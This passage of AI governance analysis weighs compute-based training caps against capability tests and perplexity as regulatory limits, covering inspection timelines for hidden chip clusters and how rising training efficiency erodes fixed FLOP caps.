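A developer that obeys a cap on computing power can't cross it by accident, so the margin mainly guards against cheating and better training methods. Inspectors would have just under four months to find a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips before it reached 10^27 FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years a model of the same capability would take only 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the cluster could train it in 13 days. A government that couldn't speed up its inspections would have to reduce the number of chips that could plausibly be missing.

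### Which yardstick for which rule

A fixed stopping level needs a measure that nobody has to interpret once the results are in. This favours measuring computing power, with a cap on training FLOP supported by a register of chips. But a fixed FLOP cap limits only the amount of computation, and the capability developers can reach within it rises every year.

Legislators could write the correction into the law by making the cap fall by a set fraction each year. The rule would still guard against developers' optimism, because no company's results or lobbying would change it. But the schedule could be wrong. If the cap halved each year while efficiency tripled, then after five years the law would permit models that would have needed 7.6 times the original cap when it passed. If the cap fell faster than efficiency rose, the law would forbid models that were once legal. It would also need separate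 limits on reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, whose contribution to capability is harder to forecast.

Capability indices and tests for dangerous abilities suit an adjustable limit. They track danger more closely than FLOP does, but someone has to replace old tests, judge doubtful scores and investigate suspicious ones. A regulator that revises its limit from evidence has to do that work anyway. It can then set each new limit in FLOP, so that companies know before a run whether they may start it. The regulator should also consider perplexity, which would show when better pretraining methods had made the current FLOP limit too generous. Perplexity alone would be a poor fixed limit, since reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity.
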